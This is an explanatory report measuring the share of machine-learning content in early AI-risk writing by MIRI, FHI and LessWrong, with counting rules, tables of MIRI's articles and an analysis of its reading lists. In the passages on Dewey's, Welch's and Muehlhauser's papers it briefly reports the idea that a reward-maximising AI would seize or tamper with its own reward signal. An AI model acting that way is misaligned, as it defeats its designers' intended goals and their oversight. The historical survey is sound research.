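# Share of machine learning content in MIRI, FHI and LessWrong output before 2016

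## The claim about early AI risk writing and how to test it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. Between 2000 and 2015, much of the writing on the subject came from people around three bodies: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University; and LessWrong, an internet forum. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning (ML), a set of methods by which a program improves at a task from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Critics say that these early writers paid little attention to machine learning. Defenders cite particular people and papers in response. The disagreement is partly about facts, which can be checked against the record the three bodies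 left.

Clara Collier made a recent version of the criticism in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares. Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, wrote of Yudkowsky that "for years he was highly skeptical of neural networks", the family of ML methods behind current systems. A vaguer complaint is more common in the field. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), "an overreliance on overly theoretical argumentation" and insularity were among the movement's past mistakes that participants named most often.

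The criticism implies that machine learning took up a small part of what these people wrote. Neither statement is quite that claim. A writer can doubt neural networks and still discuss them at length, or admire them and never mention them. Theoretical work can also be work on machine learning, since plenty of ML research is theoretical, and the interviewees were not speaking only of the years before 2016.

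If early AI risk writing did pay little attention to machine learning, critics think this was a mistake. They argue that any theory of how AI will go wrong rests on assumptions about how AI works, and that people who do not study real systems will be slow to notice when those assumptions fail. Collier's evidence is that the conclusions stayed the same when the assumptions changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to craft an AI by hand and concluded that it would end up with values nobody intended. The 2025 book assumes that companies grow AI through opaque training, and it reaches the same conclusion.

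Others accept that the share was low and offer two defences, which are often conflated. The first is that nobody could have known. Collier concedes much of this, since mainstream AI researchers in 2008 also saw little future in deep learning and Yudkowsky has since admitted the error. But this defence, unlike the second, gets weaker with every year after 2012. The second is that the method does not matter, because the danger of a superintelligence comes from its abilities and goals, however it is built. Collier anticipates this reply and asks why the book then spends so much time on the details of present systems. That is a fair question about a book from 2025, but it does not settle whether someone in 2008 was right to think in general terms. MIRI also had its own reasons, chiefly that it preferred methods it could analyse mathematically.

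Others dispute that the share was low. They hold that critics have treated a few prominent voices as representative, and that key people around the three bodies knew machine learning well and brought it into the work. A count can test that. Whether a low share was a mistake is a matter of judgement, but that judgement depends heavily on dates, which a count can also provide.

### The three bodies

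Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the group's name for advanced AI that reliably benefits people. The institute first wrote design documents for a superhuman AI, then published essays and held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. After 2012 it turned to mathematical research, much of it on idealised reasoning, decision-making and self-modification (a programme that MIRI calls agent foundations). It took its present name in about 2013, though accounts range from 2012 to 2014, and this report calls it MIRI for the whole period.

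The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Its website lists AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) alongside human enhancement, prediction markets, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and anthropics (the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute's work on AI to a wide audience. Much of what FHI published was not about AI, so any percentage depends on whether the total includes all of its publications or only those on AI.

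LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky had published the essays on rational thinking later known as the Sequences. Anyone could register, so its authors ranged from MIRI researchers to people who posted once and left. Collier dates the basic statement of MIRI's argument mostly to 2005 to 2008, across mailing lists, papers and blogs. If that is right, the argument on LessWrong came mostly from earlier writing.

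### Machine learning, deep learning and the year 2012

A spam filter illustrates the two ways to make a program. A programmer can write rules, such as rejecting any message that contains both "lottery" and "claim". Alternatively, the programmer can collect fifty thousand messages that people have already sorted and give them to a program that keeps a score for every word. The program classifies each message, compares the result with the right answer, and adjusts the scores slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the program can filter spam using these scores instead of handwritten rules.

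A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, using adjustable weights that make some count more than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered networks. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher who began graduate work on deep learning in 2013 explains why it succeeded where rival methods had failed. The network learns its own way of representing the data, which matters because people do not know how to program a good one. It builds the representation in levels, so that an image network detects edges first and whole objects later. It also uses a neuron for each attribute instead of one for each combination of attributes, so ten neurons can distinguish all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes.

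The same researcher first heard of deep learning in the summer of 2009, as an undergraduate on a neuroscience programme in Houston, in a five-minute talk that ended with the standard verdict that such networks "don't work". In late 2012 the researcher took an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team in Toronto had just won the leading image-recognition competition with a network named AlexNet. The course included a network that wrote text one character at a time. Most of the text was incoherent, with invented words that looked real. In an afternoon, the researcher's estimate of how soon human-level AI might arrive dropped from a century or more to a couple of decades.

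This is one person's memory, written down after deep learning had succeeded, so it is poor evidence of what others should have seen. It is more useful for its facts about the field at the time. Even after the competition, only a handful of groups worked on deep learning. By the time the researcher reached the University of Montreal in 2013, Hinton had left for Google and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, was about to leave for Facebook. The lack of attention between the two fields also went both ways, since the deep learning specialists at Montreal had hardly thought about the risk of extinction.

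2012 divides the period. Leaving deep learning out of writing on AI risk was in step with most AI researchers in 2008, but it was harder to justify by 2015, after three years of results. The dividing line is approximate because papers often appear a year or more after their authors start on them. The period from 2013 to 2015 is also short, so a few titles can change the findings.

If early AI risk writing ignored all of machine learning, experts' low opinion of neural networks in 2008 explains only why it ignored deep learning. By then, other kinds of machine learning were already used for spam filters and shopping recommendations and taught at universities. The researcher in *Diary of a Doomer* came across machine learning halfway through a degree that began in 2007, and was disappointed that it seemed like "glorified statistics".

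### Counting rules

A work can concern machine learning more or less closely, and three labels keep the degrees apart. The titles below are invented.

- Direct ML content: the main subject is an ML method, an ML system or an experiment with one. *How a Neural Network Trained on Racing Games Learns to Cheat* would qualify.
- Abstract-learner content: the work is about idealised agents that learn, such as reward-maximising or value-learning agents, with no working ML method. An example would be *Would a Perfect Reward-Maximiser Let Its Owner Switch It Off?*
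- Passing mention: the work uses ML only as an example or in a short passage. *Who Should Govern Artificial Intelligence?* would fall here if it had one paragraph on speech recognition.

Each work gets the closest label that fits, and a work that fits none of them counts as having no ML content.

Most of the disagreement will probably be over the abstract learners. There is a decent case for counting them as machine learning, because a reward-maximising agent is an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the branch of ML in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A problem with the ideal agent may well occur in real ones too. But an agent with unlimited computing power needs no data set or training run, and an author could write about it for years without finding out how any existing system behaves. Critics object to this distance from existing systems, so putting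 these works in the direct category would assume the critics are wrong, though excluding them would be unfair to their authors. A separate label lets readers include them in the count or leave them out.

Writing about statistics is also hard to classify. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky and LessWrong wrote a great deal about Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of revising a belief in the light of evidence, and many ML methods use the same mathematics. A paper on a program that updates beliefs has direct ML content, but an essay that teaches people to update theirs gets no label.

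Labels also depend on how much of each work the person counting has read. Someone who reads only the titles will find most direct content but miss nearly all passing mentions. A keyword search counts too much, because the word "learning" also appears in essays about schools.

### How the share moves

An imaginary institute has 40 publications, 20 of them about AI. Of the AI publications, 2 have direct ML content, 4 have abstract-learner content, 6 mention ML in passing and 8 contain nothing about ML. The other 20 publications are on unrelated subjects and never mention ML.

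| Works that count as ML | Share of all 40 works | Share of the 20 AI works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct content only | 5% | 10% |
| Direct and abstract-learner | 15% | 30% |
| Direct, abstract-learner and passing mention | 30% | 60% |

A critic could correctly report 5 per cent and a defender 60 per cent by using different denominators, meaning the full set of works counted, so a percentage means very little unless its denominator is stated. The right-hand column is fairer for a claim about writing on AI risk, since nobody expects a paper on extraterrestrial life to discuss neural networks. The column for all output shows how much of the institute's total effort went into ML.

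The choice of unit matters as much. Suppose the two direct papers are 8 pages each, and the 20 AI works together fill 800 pages, half of them in a single book. The direct share is 10 per cent by title but 2 per cent by page. If readers downloaded the AI works 16,000 times, and 4,000 of those downloads were of the two direct papers, the share by reader attention is 25 per cent. Counting titles gives a two-page note the same weight as a book, while counting pages gives more weight to wordy writing. Attention, which on a forum means votes and comments, reflects what the audience wanted as well as what writers chose to cover. It is therefore better for testing a claim about which ideas spread than a claim about what writers neglected.

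Pooling the years can also mislead. If both direct papers came out in 2015, when the institute published 4 works on AI, the direct share was 50 per cent that year and zero in every earlier year, so the pooled figure of 10 per cent doesn't match any single year. With only 20 works in total, moving one borderline paper from abstract-learner to direct raises the direct share from 10 to 15 per cent, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

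### Why counterexamples are not enough

Defenders of the early writers usually cite individual cases, such as a person who had trained neural networks or a paper that discussed reinforcement learning. Ten such papers are enough to refute the claim that nobody wrote about machine learning, but not the claim that few did, because ten papers are half of a body of 20 works and 1 per cent of a body of 1,000. Whoever collected the papers was also looking for machine learning, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble the works left out. Critics who quote a dismissive post about neural networks have the same problem, because one post is evidence of what one author thought when writing it.

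Lists made from memory also have gaps. The researcher in *Diary of a Doomer* believed that nobody had entered AI earlier out of worry about human extinction, until learning that a former internship supervisor had done so a couple of years before. If insiders can overlook someone they worked for, a short list does not prove that there were few cases.

Counting people with machine learning expertise is harder than counting papers. Someone may know machine learning thoroughly but write only about decision theory. Their expertise then adds nothing to the share of machine learning output, though it may have influenced their colleagues' thinking. A list of names also counts an adviser who visits twice a year the same as a researcher who sets the agenda, even though the researcher has more influence.

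A list of papers with direct ML content gives a minimum share once somebody has counted the total number of papers. If the list has ten papers and the total is 200, the share is at least 5 per cent. Finding the exact share requires going through the other 190.

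## MIRI's publication list, 2001 to 2015

The publication list on MIRI's website is divided into articles and books. It has 84 articles up to the end of 2015: technical reports, conference papers, book chapters, journal articles, working papers and a few brief notes. MIRI puts everything from 2001 to 2009 under one heading, which has only ten entries. Twenty-three articles date from 2011 or earlier and 61 from 2012 to 2015, so almost three quarters come from the four years in which deep learning broke through.

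### What the 84 articles are about

The table puts each article under its main subject, in the year that MIRI gives it.

| Year | Logic and self-reference | Decision theory | Forecasting and strategy | Ethics and AI goals | Learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2010 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
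| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2013 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 2014 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 2015 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| All years | 22 | 6 | 29 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 84 |

The logic papers are mostly about how a reasoning system can trust its own proofs, or those of a successor it builds, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Decision theory is about which choice is rational, often in puzzles where another agent can predict the choice. Forecasting and strategy includes estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it could improve and how rival developers might behave. The five works under "Other" are a long theory of how a mind might be organised, a chapter on cognitive biases, a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence, MIRI's 2014 research agenda and a bibliography that goes with it.

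Some of these placements are debatable. For example, two papers on the prisoner's dilemma rely on provability logic and could move from decision theory to logic. Such moves don't change the share of machine learning, which depends on how one classifies the nine papers under "Learning" and a handful elsewhere.

Logic was absent from the table until 2012, then accounted for 22 of the 53 articles from 2013 onwards, more than any other subject. The learning column is empty for 2013 and 2014, the two years after the image-recognition result that changed the field.

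Counting by title alone would give an even lower figure. No title up to 2015 contains "machine learning" or "neural network", and only three contain "learning". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), is the first article on the list with "machine learning" in its title.

### A machine learning label on a logic paper

Subject labels cannot replace reading the articles for this count. MIRI's list gives the field under which the online archive arXiv files a paper for only six of the 84 articles. Four are under artificial intelligence and one is under game theory. The only one under machine learning, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), is about logic.

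"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" deals with what a reasoner with limited time should believe about a mathematical statement that is definitely true or false but too hard to check. The main example uses a sequence of enormous numbers. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. But in many mathematical sequences the first digit is 1 about 30.1 per cent of the time, a regularity known as Benford's law. A sensible reasoner who has to answer quickly should therefore give a probability near 0.301 that the first digit is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general procedure that arrives at such answers without anyone programming them in.

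The algorithm tries many candidate probabilities for a statement. It looks at classes of statements that include this one and that short computer programs can pick out. In each class, it finds the statements it can settle in the time allowed and calculates what fraction of them are true. It then chooses the candidate that best agrees with these fractions, giving simpler classes more weight. For any sequence of statements whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin, the algorithm's answers provably approach the coin's bias.

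The arXiv label is partly justified, because the paper has a section called "A Learning Algorithm" and its procedure generalises from settled cases to unsettled ones. But the cases are theorems, the result concerns what happens in the limit, and the paper includes no experiment. On a strict reading it has no ML content, though a generous reader could call it abstract-learner content. Counting by label would include this paper but miss every other candidate on the list, including one with about ten pages on speech recognition, translation and computer vision.

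### Idealised learners

Most papers in the learning column are about agents that nobody could build. Many of these agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It weights every computer program that could have produced its observations so far by 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter showed that this agent is optimal in a precise sense, but no computer can carry out the calculation in finite time.

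Three papers work directly with ideals of this kind, and all three are clearly abstract-learner content. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009) examines when the sums such an agent has to compute are finite. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor, adapts the ideal to worlds that contain other, equally powerful agents. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) is about an agent that has to learn about a world it is part of.

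*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) started from AIXI and changed its goal. An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to seize control of the reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted. The paper proposed "value-learners", which are uncertain about what they should value and learn it from experience. This too is abstract-learner content. When Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of a draft in a Usenet thread named after the paper, Curt Welch, an early reader annoyed by the abstraction, asked how anyone could write "an entire paper about reinforcement learning machines" without mentioning the field or citing its work.

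Welch also objected that in any machine someone actually builds, hardware has to calculate how valuable an outcome is, and a clever enough agent could tamper with that hardware. In Welch's view, a value-learner would therefore have the same incentive to tamper as a reward-maximiser, and the difference between them is mainly theoretical. Tyler thought that building the goal into the agent made some difference, but accepted that it might not be enough. Welch also considered the paper's formulas unworkable, because they seemed to require the agent to predict every possible future several steps ahead. Welch still agreed with Dewey's main point about machines that learn values. Critics object that this kind of work is far removed from existing systems, and the exchange is a small example of that. However, it shows only one reader's reaction to a draft, and Tyler correctly answered that AIXI is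 itself a reinforcement learning agent.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin tried to bring the ideal closer to something computable. Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, replaced AIXI's endless collection of programs with the single program that best explains the agent's history. The best program *q* for a history *h* is the one with the highest score

P(*h* | *q*) × 4⁻ˡ

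where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce *h*, and *l* is again the program's length in bits. The search for it has to end. One program simply stores the whole history as a table and reproduces it with certainty, so if that program is *n* bits long it scores 4⁻ⁿ. A program longer than *n* bits must score less, because no probability is greater than 1. Only programs of up to *n* bits remain, and there are finitely many of those.

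Hibbard's exhaustive search is finite but impractical, since for a table of just 1,000 bits it would have to check more than 10³⁰⁰ programs. Hibbard does refer to real machine learning in the paper, naming two standard kinds of statistical model as more practical ways to represent the environment. Hibbard also notes that translation software became more accurate when it learned from large samples of language than when it followed linguists' rules, and suggests that AI could learn human values in the same way. These comments are incidental to the paper's mathematical proposal. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Hibbard used the same mathematics to describe a simulator for testing AI designs before they are built, and concluded that computationally feasible versions of the definitions would be useful. Both papers are abstract-learner content.

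De Blanc's other paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), is harder to classify. Soares later illustrated its problem with a machine that learns how to make diamonds by studying examples labelled by their carbon atoms. If the machine then adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any "carbon atoms" in its model of the world, and its goal stops referring to anything. The agent does learn, but the paper is mainly about what happens to its goal afterwards. It has no ML content under a strict definition, though a generous one would count it as abstract-learner content.

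### The three closest papers

Three articles, all from 2013 or later, have some claim to direct ML content.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) measures how quickly algorithms improve, to judge how quickly an AI might improve itself. One domain is machine learning, and the others are logic-puzzle solvers, the games of chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations and operations research. The report's evidence on machine learning comes from published results and experts' opinions, not new experiments. The machine learning material fills about ten of the report's 50 pages and is longer than several other whole papers on the list.

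Grace found that accuracy in machine learning had generally been improving more and more slowly. Programs for analysing the grammar of sentences, for instance, went from 60–77 per cent accuracy in 1989 to 90 per cent in 1992, but had only reached about 93 per cent by 2008. Speech recognition made fewer errors with more training data, but improved so slowly that, by one extrapolation, perfect transcription of broadcast news would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. Some vision tasks were an exception. Grace quoted a 2013 email from Yann LeCun about the victory of Geoffrey Hinton's team at image recognition, with an error rate of about 15 per cent when everyone else's was about 25. LeCun attributed the win to an old method, a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

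Grace's 2013 MIRI report contained a clear account of the deep learning breakthrough from one of the field's pioneers. Grace placed this account under anecdotal evidence, and the report's conclusion still describes machine learning as making "steeply diminishing progress" in many areas. That was a fair summary of the figures Grace had collected, most of which predate the breakthrough. In a later note on the report, the research project AI Impacts warned that machine learning in particular had advanced much faster by 2017.

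The report is mainly about algorithms in general, and machine learning is one of its six examples, so under a strict count it is a passing mention. This clearly understates its ten pages of machine learning data. Under a generous count, the whole report is direct content, which is too high because four fifths of it is about other things.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) came closer to the concerns of people who train ML systems. Soares observed that nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it from examples, and perhaps they could teach a machine human values in a similar way. Much of the paper covers how that could go wrong. Soares retold a well-known parable in which a program trained to detect tanks hidden in woods did very well on the test photographs. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without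 from a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness. A machine trained on scenes of happy and suffering people might similarly assign high value to smiling puppets, because the examples included no puppets. Soares suggested that such a system should detect when its examples leave a question open and request clarification.

Soares also discussed inverse reinforcement learning, an ML technique for inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Soares thought existing versions were not enough because people care about more than what they observe. For example, someone whose friend is in danger wants the friend to be safe, not just to be told so.

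This paper is better classed as abstract-learner content, though a generous reading would count it as direct machine learning content. Its learner is a hypothetical superintelligence, and Soares gave no algorithm, dataset or experiment. The paper explains a good deal about what might go wrong with machine learning, but nothing about how well any existing system worked. The case for counting it as direct content is that learning from labelled examples is the most common machine learning method, and misleading training data is an everyday problem in the field.

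Kaj Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015) starts from the same difficulty, that a machine may need concepts such as well-being or rights that nobody can define exactly. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and suggested that an AI using similar rules might end up with similar concepts. Sotala also posted about the paper on LessWrong, in *My new paper*, and explained in the comments that the aim was a system able to learn concepts for itself without being given a complete definition.

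The 2015 paper takes its evidence from the study of human minds and suggests a learning system for later work. Experiments were part of a follow-up project, for which Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists a recommended grant of $20,000 and a particular interest in deep learning. The paper counts as abstract-learner content, or as direct content if proposing machine concept learning is enough.

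### Passing mentions

Four more articles mention machine learning briefly. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* also tells the tank story, as a warning about neural networks. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, opens with a bank whose ML algorithm for assessing mortgage applications may be discriminating by race. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Hibbard, argues for predicting the behaviour of future AI from its mathematical structure, with reinforcement learners as an example. A generous reader could count it as abstract-learner content.

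The fourth is the most revealing because it explains why existing systems were left out. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2013) states in a footnote that its discussion of an AI's goals does not refer to those of "today's reinforcement learning agents". It argues that such an agent might hijack its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. The paper has in mind a future design with goals about the state of the world. The omission was therefore a deliberate choice, not ignorance of the field, and it was also a bet that advanced AI would not grow out of the learning systems of the time.

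The four are a minimum, because the longer works surely contain other passing mentions. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) alone has more than 280 pages.

### The share under each rule

In the table below, the lower figure in each range comes from applying the labels strictly, and the higher one comes from counting every borderline case as machine learning.

| Works that count as ML | 2001–2011 (23 articles) | 2012–2015 (61 articles) | All 84 |
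|---|---|---|---|
| Direct content only | 0 (0%) | 0–3 (0–5%) | 0–3 (0–4%) |
| Direct and abstract-learner | 2–3 (9–13%) | 6–9 (10–15%) | 8–12 (10–14%) |
| Direct, abstract-learner and passing mention | at least 3–4 (13–17%) | at least 10–11 (16–18%) | at least 13–15 (15–18%) |

The three works that might count as direct are by Grace, Soares and Sotala. In the second row, the early period includes de Blanc's 2009 paper and Dewey's paper, and the generous count adds de Blanc's 2011 paper. The later period includes Hibbard's two papers and the four learning papers of 2015, and the generous count adds Grace's report, the paper by Muehlhauser and Hibbard, and the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues.

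On these figures, the critics are right about MIRI's formal publications. Under the narrowest rule, the share is at or near zero in both periods, and even the generous count has no article whose main subject is a working ML system. The second row is the best evidence for the defenders, with roughly one article in eight about learning in some form. That is a real strand of work, but less than half the size of the strand on logic.

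The overall share barely changed, from 9–13 per cent before 2012 to 10–15 per cent from 2012 on. The difference is not meaningful, because one article accounts for more than four percentage points in the early period. Within the later period, the six articles in the strict count all date from 2012 or 2015, with none among the 39 published in 2013 and 2014. If MIRI was responding to deep learning, the response did not appear in its publication list for at least two years, and it then took the form of papers on ideal learners and value learning.

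Only four works are clearly not about AI: the chapter on cognitive biases, the paper on embryos, and Grace's two historical case studies, on the physicist Leó Szilárd and on the Asilomar conference about genetic engineering. Leaving them out raises every share by less than one percentage point.

The machine learning share is lower when measured in pages instead of titles. The 84 articles total roughly 1,800 pages. The nine in the learning column have about 70, and Grace's pages on machine learning bring that to about 80, or between 4 and 5 per cent. Most of the learning papers are short, and the longest works are on other subjects.

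### How far to trust the list

MIRI dates works inconsistently, sometimes by the first version and sometimes by a later one. *Corrigibility*, a paper on AI that accepts correction, is listed under 2014 because it began as a technical report that year, although MIRI presented it at a workshop in 2015. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also began as a 2014 technical report, but it is listed under 2015. A report that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote in July 2013 is listed under 2013, although Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, announced its release in late 2014. Sotala's paper on concepts was also public by late 2014, so the learning column's zero for that year depends on MIRI's choice of date.

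*The Value Learning Problem* first appeared in January 2015, and an edited version followed in March 2016, according to *Revisions*, MIRI's incomplete record of changes to its papers. Classifying a later version may credit 2015 with ideas from 2016, so this report classifies the January 2015 text.

Most of these shifts stay within one of the two periods, except at the end of 2015. MIRI lists three papers from a February 2016 workshop under 2016, although they were probably written in 2015. One is Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which would probably count as abstract-learner content. Including all three would raise the strict share for the later period in the second row from 6 of 61 to 7 of 64, or from 10 to 11 per cent.

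Outside authors affect the count more. Hibbard did not work for MIRI, yet wrote two of the six articles in the strict count for the later period. Without them the strict share falls to 4 of 59, or 7 per cent. At least one of the two may be listed because it won a prize. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, recalled that the paper won an award from MIRI for the best safety paper at its conference. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), a journal article on closely related questions from the same year, is not on the list. Several other articles have authors from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and one of them was first an FHI technical report, so adding the two institutes' totals would count some works twice.

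Counting titles also inflates logic's share. Many of the 2013 logic entries are short notes, one of them a single page, and they lower the share of every other topic for that year.

The biggest gap is what MIRI's people wrote and said elsewhere. The 84 articles leave out four books from 2013 to 2015 that MIRI lists separately, one of which collects a debate on AI between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They also leave out talks and blog posts, where an author could comment on a new ML result without writing a paper. Sotala did so within months of the concept-learning paper, when *Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015) began a LessWrong series about giving AI systems and people similar concepts. The forum files it under machine learning, but none of the series counts towards MIRI's total.

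## MIRI's reading lists and research agenda, 2013 to 2016

MIRI's reading lists and research agenda set out what it wanted people to learn and work on, while its publications are the work its researchers finished. Space in the lists and agenda was limited, so MIRI had to decide what to leave out. This makes them quick to count and good evidence of priorities, but they are weak evidence of what the staff knew. An institute may leave a subject off a reading list because nobody there has studied it, or because everybody has and the planned work does not use it.

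### The 2013 course list

In January 2013, a few months after an image-recognition result made deep learning famous, MIRI's Louie Helm published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a list of subjects for people who wanted to do MIRI's kind of research. Helm (2013) recalled first seeing Friendly AI as a programming problem, then deciding it was mostly a mathematical one. The list has 22 subjects, each with a reason to study it and matching courses at four universities. One reader estimated that studying all 22 would amount to a double degree in computer science and mathematics.

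| Group | Subjects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and foundations | Set theory, mathematical logic, computability, incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory, category theory | 7 |
| Computing | Functional programming, algorithms, quantum computing, parallel computing, program verification | 5 |
| Other mathematics | Discrete mathematics, linear algebra, numerical analysis | 3 |
| Probability and statistics | Discrete probability, Bayesian inference, probability theory | 3 |
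| Human minds | Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | 2 |
| Machine learning | Machine learning | 1 |
| General AI | Artificial intelligence | 1 |

Machine learning is therefore 1 of the 22 subjects, or about 5 per cent. A more generous count could include linear algebra and discrete probability, which Helm recommended partly as groundwork for machine learning, for a total of 3 in 22, or 14 per cent. Logic and foundations make up 32 per cent.

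The order of the list also shows that Helm treated machine learning as preparation for work in logic and foundations. Machine learning is 17th and general AI 18th, followed by the last four subjects, all in logic and foundations. Helm wrote that mainstream AI had useful techniques but no general method, and that researchers would have to "go back to mathematics and build our own methods ourselves".

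The machine learning entry mentions clustering and mixture models, which are standard ways of sorting data into groups. Neural networks come up only in the linear algebra entry, as something linear algebra helps to analyse. Deep learning is the last of four further suggestions in the closing line, after formal epistemology, game theory and decision theory. A critic can fairly point to that position, but at the start of 2013 only a handful of research groups worked on deep learning, and many such lists would not have mentioned it.

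In the comments, one of Helm's colleagues explained that MIRI was looking at this stage for great mathematicians, who could turn philosophical questions into mathematical ones, rather than great programmers. Few readers objected, and the longest argument was about the merits of functional programming. One computer science graduate who had never taken a course in machine learning or AI thought a cursory understanding of most such topics was enough for now, and suggested adding cryptography.

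Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to the premise. He expected the goals of any general intelligence to emerge from a huge number of weak constraints acting together. He thought such a system might be friendly and stable, but nobody could prove it, so mathematics was of no use, at least for now. His objection applies rather well to neural networks, though he was not writing about them.

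### The 2014 guide

In November 2014 MIRI replaced Helm's list with a guide by Soares. The guide began with four basic subjects: set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models. It then listed papers on six areas of current research, followed by seven optional subjects such as topology and type theory. Soares had dropped the machine learning course, and at first the guide didn't include a textbook on general AI either.

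The remaining subject closest to machine learning was probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. ML researchers use them too, so the share of machine learning among the 11 general subjects is either zero or 1 in 11, depending on whether graphical models are counted as machine learning.

Soares told readers that MIRI's research at the time was mainly mathematics, and that many people wrongly expected it to be software engineering or machine learning. The research assumed unlimited but finite computing power. Soares did not think this assumption was realistic, but hoped that solving the easier version would reveal which questions needed answers.

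A reader asked why the AI textbook had gone. Soares replied that Helm, working before MIRI turned to technical research, had collected subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while the new guide kept only what a newcomer needed to follow that research. Functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing and parallel computing had gone as well, so machine learning was not singled out. The omission still suggests that MIRI's research used little machine learning, because Soares thought that someone who followed the guide could get close to the forefront of that research.

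Another reader, who was trying to build a general AI at home in the evenings, found the omission alarming and thought MIRI's research was "so far removed from practical application" that its claims were hard to take seriously. Every real AI program simplifies so that it can run in a reasonable time. If those simplifications break a safety theory's assumptions, the theory doesn't protect any program that someone actually builds.

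### Shannon's chess algorithm

Soares answered with a comparison to computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly on a fast enough computer. It lists every possible move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that each player chooses the best move.

The method is easier to see in a smaller game, where two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, either move leaves the opponent with one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. Chess has the same structure, but it has too many positions for anyone to list.

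According to Soares, Shannon needed ingenuity and a good grasp of computer science to find this procedure, but not the practical programming tricks of 1950. Those tricks became essential over the next half-century, which ended with Deep Blue beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In his view, Friendly AI had not yet reached the stage computer chess was at in 1950. Soares said that knowledge of current AI was already useful and expected it to become crucial eventually, but did not consider it a prerequisite for MIRI's research at the time.

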